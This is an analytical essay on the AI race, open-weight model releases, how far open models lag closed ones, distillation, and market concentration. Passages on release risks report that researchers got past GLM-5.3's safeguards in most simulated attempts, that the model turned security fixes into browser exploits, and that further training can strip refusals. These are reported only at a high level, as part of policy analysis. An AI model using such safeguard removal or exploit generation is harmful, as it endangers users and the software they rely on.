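Most of the models simplify the race to a contest with one prize, in which every precaution slows development and a disaster hurts everyone equally. Customers who pay for reliability would weaken the assumption that precautions always slow developers down. Arguments about a race between nations often rest on the assumption of a single prize. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject it for the United States and China, arguing that their rivalry is not a race and would not be worth running if it were. If there is no finishing line, being slightly ahead on a given day matters very little, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model then implies that cutting corners gains a developer little too. Believing in a finishing line can still do harm, because competitors act on that belief.

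There is little direct evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

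The experimenters had predicted, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that attitudes to risk would explain who gambled. Neither prediction held up. In analyses they ran afterwards, the rival did seem to matter. In their fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one, and players who were behind tended to gamble more than players who were ahead. These patterns deserve caution because they were found after the main predictions had failed. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the models are mostly about disasters that everyone shares. But players also tended to switch to safe choices after a rival played safe, which is roughly the response that Fudenberg and Koh's argument for visible restraint depends on.

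The companies have given mixed signals. Open-weight releases such as DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 prompted responses from rivals, though it is hard to separate the effect on safety from ordinary price competition. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, and published them anyway. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve twelve days later. This exchange gives some support to the idea that one laboratory's openness can encourage another's, unlike the secrecy assumed in simpler race models. However, the two companies shared information about capability, which can speed up a close race. Ding notes that nobody can tell from public records whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's release plans. A case from mathematics is clearer. OpenAI says it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem,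 a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

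## Releasing model weights: what is shared, what is withheld and what it risks

A developer releasing an AI model decides separately whether to publish the weights, the code, the training data and the training recipe, and on what terms. Theoretical models of the AI race mostly treat these choices as a single decision about openness.

Meta made a fairly typical release on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, which uses 42 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download the weights from several sites, including Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. Meta also supplied code for running the model efficiently, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for training it further. The announcement does not offer Meta's training data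 or the recipe, which covers how a developer filters its data, orders the training stages and decides what to reward. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free, which implies that some cannot.

### What the recipient adds and the developer gives up

To run Muse Spark Open at home, a user needs two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which together can hold the whole model. The speed of their memory then limits how fast they can generate text. If every weight takes up one byte, the computers have to read 42 gigabytes per token, which takes 0.035 seconds at each machine's speed of 1.2 terabytes a second. The pair can produce at most about 29 tokens a second if they take turns, and twice that if they split the work on each token perfectly. That is comfortable for one person, but a hospital with hundreds of staff would have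 to rent or buy data-centre chips.

It would also need engineers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of about 1,400 developers. They named the cost of computing most often as an obstacle to using open models (27 per cent), followed by security and compliance (26), maintenance (24) and difficulty of deployment (23). Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Developers got open models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

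Adapting a model takes far less computation than building one. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token (C ≈ 6 × N × D), so training 42 billion active weights on another billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. One H100 chip could do that much arithmetic in about a week, though the job needs many such chips to hold the model. The total is less than a two-thousandth of the computation DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. A university could afford this, and so could someone who wanted to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

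*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair failed safeguards or withdraw the model. After a release, it can do none of this with the copies. Users also benefit from this loss of control, because they can keep their data on their own machines and nobody else can change or discontinue a model they have built a service around.

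### Degrees of openness

Programmers have long agreed that "open source" means anyone may use, study, change and share a program, and that the programmer publishes the source code to make this practical. It is less obvious what counts as the source of a language model. The European Open Source AI Index notes that some people count the training code and others count the training data too. Weights alone are a bit like a finished program without its source code, except that people can alter them quite easily by further training.

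The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. It did so amid what OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* describes as a flood of models claiming to be "open". The AI definition keeps the four freedoms and asks for three things:

- the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

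The Open Source AI Definition requires a description of the training data but not the data itself. A hospital that trained a model on patients' records could describe the records without publishing them. Mozilla supported this choice at the time, arguing that sharing full datasets is hard in practice and that a stricter rule would disqualify much otherwise open work. It acknowledged that others would disagree. Their objection has some merit, since a description of a dataset does not let anyone search it for private information or copied books.

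In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Confusingly, its report prints the ten criteria of the older software definition beside this result, and those do not mention training data. Approved licences are more common. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that OSI approves, but adds that this does not make them open-source AI. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has an MIT licence that permits almost any use, commercial or not, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its training data and methods as undisclosed.

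| Degree of openness | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers from the developer's servers | Meta's Muse Wonder |
| Weights, restricted licence | A copy to run and adapt, within limits on use | Muse Spark Open |
| Weights, permissive licence | A copy to run, adapt and sell | GLM-5.2 |
| Open-source AI, as OSI defines it | Also the training code and a full account of the data | None of Mozilla's sixteen |
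| Fully open | Also the data | A Swiss public consortium's national model |

For most businesses, the step from the first row to the second or third matters most, because they no longer depend on the supplier. Scientists and regulators need the last two rows, because without them nobody outside the company can establish what data a model was trained on, or whether that data included questions from the tests used to rank it.

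### How far behind open models are

Rankings of that kind are the main evidence on how open models compare with closed ones. Epoch AI combines the results of many such tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far, found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the time since.

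Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 (153.5). By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day of its release, and the lag grew daily until a better open model appeared. But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

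The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The frontier moves faster than any single company because different companies take the lead at different times, but the comparison still suggests that four months is at the low end of the range.

Other groups have dated particular models or skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched GLM-5.2 to older closed models in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI gave open models 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated company networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber skills, which it reported in October through Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test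 of reasoning about furniture assembly. The newest estimate comes from the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, averaged over five months | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4 months |
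| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 93 days |

These figures agree fairly well given the different methods behind them, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI thought the cyber gap was narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is closer to that earlier range. The difference may come only from the two organisations' use of different tests, or it may also reflect the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether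 open models would repeat that jump.

Averages also hide how much the gap between open and closed models varies by task. In September Mozilla found that open models matched or beat closed ones at building websites. But on professional work graded by experts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Claude Fable 5 about 63 per cent of the time.

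The true lag is probably longer than any of these numbers, for two reasons that Epoch AI gives itself. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. And closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and uses it internally until April, and an open developer finishes an equal model in July and publishes it in August. The public sees a lag of four months, from April to August. The real one is six, from January to July:

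true lag = measured lag + time the closed model was held back − time the open model was held back

Some closed models never reach the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Epoch AI's index leaves out models without enough public test results.

### Distillation, and what would happen if the leaders stopped

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the non-profit Ai2, is somewhat surprised that the lag is so short even though the leading American companies have vastly more chips, data and users. He attributes much of the catching up to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*).

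In the textbook version, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Its loss is

−(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each q is the teacher's probability for a token and each p is the student's. If the teacher gives three candidate tokens 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a student that copies those figures has a loss of 0.90, the lowest possible. A student that gives them 90, 5 and 5 per cent has a loss of 1.26. The student thus learns which alternatives were nearly as good, which ordinary text does not reveal. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only the text, so a competitor has to train on the teacher's written answers. That is still a bargain, because the teacher has already done the expensive work of finding good answers to hard questions.

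People disagree about how much open developers depend on distillation. Lambert thinks it matters less as reinforcement learning takes over, since a model that improves by practising tasks gains less from imitating a better one. He also stresses that Chinese laboratories build on each other's published ideas, so some of their progress comes from sharing among open developers. In August, *GLM-5.3*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, discussed how a model as small as GLM-5.3 could match the leading public American ones. Its simplest explanation is that Z.ai, the developer, is very good at its job. Z.ai's line of models dates back to March 2021, well before ChatGPT was available to copy. These are an informed observer's judgements, not measurements, and the lag alone cannot show how much open developers depend on distillation.

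A small calculation shows why. Say the leader gains R points a month on some index. The follower gains r points a month from its own research, and distillation closes a fraction k of the remaining gap G each month. The gap stays constant when the two move at the same speed:

R = r + k × G, so G = (R − r)/k

Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month (R = 2). A follower that does no research of its own (r = 0) and closes a quarter of the gap each month by copying (k = 0.25) stays 8 points behind. A follower that gains 1.6 points a month from its own research (r = 1.6) and closes only a twentieth of the gap by copying (k = 0.05) also stays 8 points behind. An observer would measure the same four-month lag in both cases.

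If the leader stops, the pure copier closes in on the leader's last model but never passes it, and is still 1.8 points behind after six months. The mostly independent follower takes the lead after about four and a half months. This difference matters in Bostrom's example, where a last piece of safety work takes six months. If open developers rely mainly on distillation, a pause by the closed laboratories slows nearly everyone, and the leaders keep their lead. Otherwise, the Chinese laboratories take the lead before the safety work is finished unless they pause too.

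A closed laboratory can also stop imitators from copying its best model, without pausing development, by keeping that model off the market. This protects the laboratory's lead but harms the public, because paying customers lose access along with the imitators.

### Why firms give models away, and why they stop

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open three days after launching a stronger model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it withheld. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, said that for reasons of security and performance the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, but that it wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Withholding Muse Wonder's weights is hard to reconcile with a recent suggestion by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that it could be dangerous if competitors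 kept their most powerful models secret.

Meta has a commercial reason to release model weights, though not an obvious one. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business to sell them through. But companies can gain from lowering the price of whatever their customers use alongside their main product. Meta makes its money from advertising, so cheap AI hurts it far less than it hurts OpenAI or Anthropic, which have to charge for their models. Patience argues that open models limit what those companies can charge even without winning many customers.

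Kitson also connects the release with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. This seems a weak explanation for Muse Spark Open, because the exemption is for free and open-source licences, and a licence with commercial limits probably does not qualify.

Chinese laboratories have their own reasons for releasing weights. A foreign bank may be unwilling to send its customers' data to a server in China, but it can run a Chinese model on its own machines. The developer can still sell a service, because most users lack the hardware to run the model themselves. Z.ai, for example, sells subscriptions to GLM-5.2 while giving the model away. A company can also use what researchers find when they experiment on its model, and Lambert says researchers everywhere now experiment on Alibaba's Qwen. He describes adoption as brutally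 concentrated, so a new open model has to be very good before anyone tries it.

National rivalry plays a part on both sides. Wang wants the centre of open development to stay in the United States, though for most of 2026 it was in China. Lambert (2026) points out in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Meta's model and one from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one.

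None of these motives guarantees that releases will continue, since companies seem to release models when it helps them but withhold those they hope to sell. Meta published its Llama models for years, launched the first Muse Spark as a closed service in April 2026, and opened a later version in October. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus for its own service, according to Epoch AI's records.

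### The case against release

The main safety objection is that releasing a model's weights makes its dangerous abilities permanently available to everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, accepts that open-weight models bring large benefits, particularly to people with few resources. But it warns that these models' safeguards are easier to remove, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the models run outside a monitored service.

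GLM-5.3 has become the test case for releasing model weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the controls in between 64 and 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had already called the previous model's safeguards and security "mixed", and AISI says safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models.

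Software makers often publish a security fix some time before the update reaches users. In an October experiment described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to produce working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. In the worst case, a person only had to open a web page to be affected.

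One reply from defenders of openness is that the same models protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also gives the opposing view of Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. He thinks Delangue overstates the case, because a gang of extortionists can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different victims. A large software company with its own security team probably gains from having GLM-5.3, while a clinic with one part-time technician is probably worse off.

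The other reply, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made in 2024, is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. Criminals, for instance, already had alternatives to Z.ai's models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) mentions models built for hacking that sellers were offering on darknet forums in early 2025.

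Marginal risk is the right question, but the evidence does not answer it well. The Firefox experiment shows what an attack costs with GLM-5.3. Estimating the marginal risk also requires knowing what the attack costs with the best earlier open model or with a skilled human, and how many more people can now afford it. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there is weak evidence that an attack would succeed against a well-run company.

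The test also has a flaw when many developers apply it in turn. If each release adds only 5 per cent to the existing risk, each looks acceptable, yet after twenty releases the risk is 2.65 times what it was. The first developer gets most of the blame, and every later one can truthfully say that the ability is already available. Somebody has to monitor the total risk, but no single developer has a reason to do so.

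### A ban, and the alternatives to one

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in the September 2026 edition of its report that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" over the previous six weeks. The decision continued a policy from 2024, when the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models for growing risks but not restrict them yet.

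A ban could forbid American developers to publish weights above some level of capability, or forbid Americans to use foreign weights. At the time, a rule against publishing would have covered few of the strongest open models, because nearly all of them were Chinese. It would have stopped Meta from publishing such models while leaving Z.ai and Moonshot free to do so. Supporters can fairly reply that the closed American models are more dangerous, so the rule would matter most if one of their owners decided to release the weights.

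Banks and hospitals would obey a rule against foreign models, but criminals would keep their copies. Governments can more easily restrict what their own offices use. On the day it published Kitson's article, TechCentral.ie also reported that US federal agencies were no longer allowed to use DeepSeek.

The remaining oversight is mostly voluntary and largely does not apply to open models. The Next Web reports that a White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models apparently does not cover open ones so far.

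Delaying the release of weights is the simplest compromise, because it adds to the preparation time that, according to AISI, defenders already get from the lag. Anthropic gave trusted defenders such a head start with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for anything similar. A delay of several months might work, but an open developer would lose much of its appeal, since a rival would probably have a better model by then.

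Developers could also let vetted researchers examine a model's weights without publishing them. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to weights, and this arrangement would allow that research at far less risk than publication. It would not help a bank that wants to stop depending on its supplier. The developer might also choose researchers it likes, unless someone independent did the vetting.

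A third approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that later users can recover less of it from the model. This looks more promising for biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised, than for hacking, where a model that can find software flaws in order to fix them already has most of what it needs to exploit them.

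## Whether open models reduce concentration

Supporters of open weights usually answer the safety objections by arguing that if anyone can copy a good model, a few companies can no longer control AI. This is the most important claim for open models in the debate Leo XIV joined, because he wants AI out of the hands of monopolies. The claim can also be checked, at least roughly.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market:

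HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms far more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a thousand equal firms scores 10. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Suppose four companies sell closed models and have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the market. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Another developer then publishes an open model, and ten hosts, which are companies that run a published model and charge for its answers, start to sell it. The hosts take half the market, split equally between them, and each closed company loses half its share. There are now fourteen sellers, four with 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent and ten with 5 per cent each, and the HHI falls to 750 +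 250 = 1,000. But there are only five developers, and the one that made the open model accounts for half of all sales, so the HHI counted by developer rises to 750 + 2,500 = 3,250.

Both figures are correct. A hospital worried about prices should count sellers, because ten hosts selling the same model can undercut one another. Someone who worries, as Leo does, that a few people decide how chatbots talk about euthanasia should count developers, because most hosts sell the model as the developer trained it. If all fourteen sellers buy their chips from one company, the HHI for chips is 10,000 both before and after the release.

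The result also depends on how successful the open model is. If it takes a fraction x of the market in this example, the HHI by developer is

3,000 × (1 − x)² + 10,000 × x²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, would fall from 3,000 to about 2,310 if one open model had 23 per cent of the market, but would return to 3,000 if that model had 46 per cent. Two open models with a quarter of the market each would bring it down to 2,000. So open models reduce concentration among developers if there are several good ones, or if a single one gains only a moderate market share.

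### Downloads

The longest record of who uses open models comes from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models there between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Most of its comparisons include only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automatic software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses.

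Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads of open models. By 2025 their share was marginal. Much of the change began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were released in 2022, because thousands of hobbyists adapted it to particular artistic styles. The share of downloads held by companies of all kinds fell from about 70 per cent to 37 per cent, while the share held by people with no listed affiliation rose from 17 per cent to 39 per cent.

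Concentration began to rise again in 2025. Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and American developers had 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had about 14 per cent. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) also find that Chinese developers overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and that the gap has widened since.

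The open models people download have also become less transparent. In 2022, 79.3 per cent of downloads were of models with disclosed training data, but by 2025 only 39 per cent were. More people now make and adapt models, but they know less about the data used to train them.

Download shares depend on whether a model is credited to its original developer or to the account that uploaded it. The account with the largest share of downloads of recent models, at 16.4 per cent, was lmstudio-community, which mostly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues therefore repeated some of their calculations, crediting each model's original developer.

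Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which has an interest in a flourishing market for open models, though they published their dataset so that others can check it. A bigger problem is that downloads are a poor measure of use. A bank may download a model once and send it a billion requests. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about one two-thousandth the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open, so a typical download has little to do with frontier AI. Because nobody can download a closed model, these figures only show who leads among open models, not whether open models have taken any market share from closed ones.

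### Tokens and money

OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers send requests to many companies' models, has records of use for both open and closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) uses this data to estimate the share of use that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Taboga works at Italy's central bank and, unlike most people who publish such figures, has no product to sell.

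| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | The four laboratories' closed models (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share fell steeply because use of their closed models grew nearly fortyfold while use of all other models grew more than 200-fold. Nearly all of the fall came in 2026. DeepSeek published R1, the first open model to worry investors, on 20 January 2025, and a year later the four had lost only two percentage points of share. A good, cheap open model was evidently not enough by itself to reduce their share much.

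OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) suggests that open models gained share in 2026 because they became good enough to run agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Agents had overtaken people as users of tokens early that year. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. The number of hosts and other suppliers rose from 78 to 131, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money.

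The gap between tokens and money is as wide at Vercel, an American company that sells tools for building websites and runs a similar gateway to AI models. According to Vercel, open-weight models' share of its tokens rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 36 per cent in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports 56 per cent for August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports more than 70 per cent for October. In August, however, open models received 14 per cent of customer spending, while Anthropic received 64 per cent. Anthropic's share alone puts the HHI by spending at 4,096 or more. That share had been at least 61 per cent in every month since December, so open models took over most of the traffic without weakening Anthropic's lead in spending.

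Shares of tokens and spending together give the relative price:

(closed spending ÷ closed tokens) ÷ (open spending ÷ open tokens)

On Vercel in August, closed models accounted for 86% of spending but only 44% of tokens, with open models making up the rest. Customers therefore paid about 7.8 times as much per token for closed models, on average. On OpenRouter in November the ratio was about ten.

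OpenRouter also reports that the average price of a token fell by 84 per cent between January and late November. Part of this fall came from agents doing more of the work, because they re-read the same text many times and suppliers charge much less for text they have recently processed. For people using models directly, the price paid per million tokens halved, from 82 cents in early January to 41 cents in November, though part of that fall may come from people choosing cheaper models.

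Both companies make their money as intermediaries between customers and suppliers, and they gain when customers shop around. Their customers are also unusual because they have already chosen a service designed to make switching easy.

Surveys of larger businesses give very different results. The widely quoted figure that three companies hold 88 per cent of the American business market comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, the annual report on business AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In November 2025 they asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies what share of their work went to each model, and weighted the answers by the size of each company's use. Anthropic had 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. These shares put the HHI between 2,770 and 2,914, depending on how the remaining 12 per cent is divided. Open models' share had fallen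 from 19 per cent to 11 in a year.

Menlo Ventures has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) repeated the 88 per cent figure in September as a reason to support open weights. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works at Reflection, which makes open models. By then the survey was ten months old and predated nearly all the growth on OpenRouter and Vercel.

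Another investor's survey put OpenAI first. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that the venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies and found that OpenAI had 56 per cent of spending on models, about twice Menlo's figure. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's survey put one of its own investments first, although the two also questioned different kinds of company.

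OSI cites Mozilla's estimate for a broader market, which is much less favourable to open models than the two gateways' figures.

| Source and date | Whose use it covers | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | American businesses | not given | 11% |
| Mozilla, cited by OSI, mid-2026 | AI models generally | 20% | 4% |
| Kitson, August 2026 | Vercel's customers | 56% | 14% |
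| OpenRouter, November 2026 | OpenRouter's customers | 78% | about a quarter |

*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) explains why competition lawyers cannot rely on a single measure of market share. Revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic measure different things, and none covers the whole market. A bank that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines adds one download but no visible tokens, web visits or revenue for the developer. A student using a free chatbot adds web visits and tokens but no revenue. Lawyers normally define a market, measure shares, then infer power from those shares. Thomas argues that when the shares are this unreliable, authorities have to combine these steps and examine the effects of competition directly, which in practice means asking whether a company could raise its prices without losing its customers.

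The missing part of the market may be very large. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls every existing measure of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen the big cloud companies say how much of their traffic goes to open models. Lambert reports that one American host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day just for models that customers have adapted. That is more than 280 trillion a week, compared with 250 trillion a week for all of OpenRouter in late November.

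### Many hosts, few developers

Many hosts do sell the same open model, as assumed in the HHI example. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests sent in the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that directs customers to hosts of open models. Of its 29 hosts, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models.

Demand was far more concentrated than supply. The most popular family of models received 32.0 per cent of the requests and the top five received 87.4 per cent. The HHI was 2,020. The top two families were both DeepSeek's and together received 57.3 per cent, so the HHI by developer was at least 3,280, almost the same as in the invented example.

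Most hosts charged within 5 per cent of the developer's price for popular models. That could mean competition had pushed prices down to cost, or that hosts copied the developer's price list. Prices had some room to fall, because sending requests for one Qwen model to cheaper hosts cut the bill by 37.8 per cent compared with official prices. Hosts differed more in speed, reliability and the length of text they accepted than in price, so switching between them is a little harder than one might expect when they all run the same model file.

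Several of the authors work for the company that runs AI Ping, which benefits from evidence that choosing among hosts saves money. Nearly 90 per cent of the requests came from China, and the authors say their figures are not global market shares.

### What investors made of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors bet on which companies will profit from AI, so their reactions to open models are useful evidence, though hard to interpret. Taboga compares the two releases that moved markets most.

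DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1 and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's nearest equivalent cost about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also said that it had trained the underlying model for about $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and that analysts have since questioned. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, cost more than R1, at $3 and $15, but less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 and $30, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $10 and $50. K3 also generated long outputs, and running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, 29 per cent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as on GLM-5.2.

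| Change in price | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | n/a | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |

In January 2025 investors sold shares in chip makers, apparently because they thought AI would need fewer chips. In July 2026 the shares of two other Chinese developers of open models fell the most. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish good models but have other large businesses, lost only about 1 per cent. Taboga concludes that a strong new open model threatens companies that sell models and little else.

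Taboga does not claim that any of this shows cause and effect. Both periods fell during earnings season, and in July 2026 semiconductor shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating. The choice of dates was also partly a matter of judgement.

The bet against Nvidia turned out badly. The company's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, which increased demand for the chips that generate them. Demand for Moonshot's K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity within days, and it had to stop taking new subscribers.

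Taboga argues more broadly that open models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Customers buy a working service, which includes software that manages the model, connections to other programs, up-to-date information, computing capacity, and a contract with someone they can hold responsible. A published model file contains none of these. Similarly, free web servers in the 1990s took business from companies that sold web servers, but they helped build the commercial internet, which needed databases and later cloud computing, and the companies selling those grew rich.

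### Chips, clouds and customers

If profits move to the businesses around the model as models get cheaper, concentration in those businesses matters more. Chips are the most concentrated part. Common estimates for 2025 gave Nvidia more than 80 per cent of the AI chips on open sale, which puts the HHI above 6,400. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for them and for Nvidia.

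Cloud computing as a whole is less concentrated than the model market. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had 29 per cent of the world cloud market, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, according to Synergy Research Group. Those shares give an HHI of at least 1,410, about half the figure for models in Menlo's survey. But they cover every kind of cloud computing, including ordinary data storage, and the market for renting thousands of AI chips at once is probably more concentrated.

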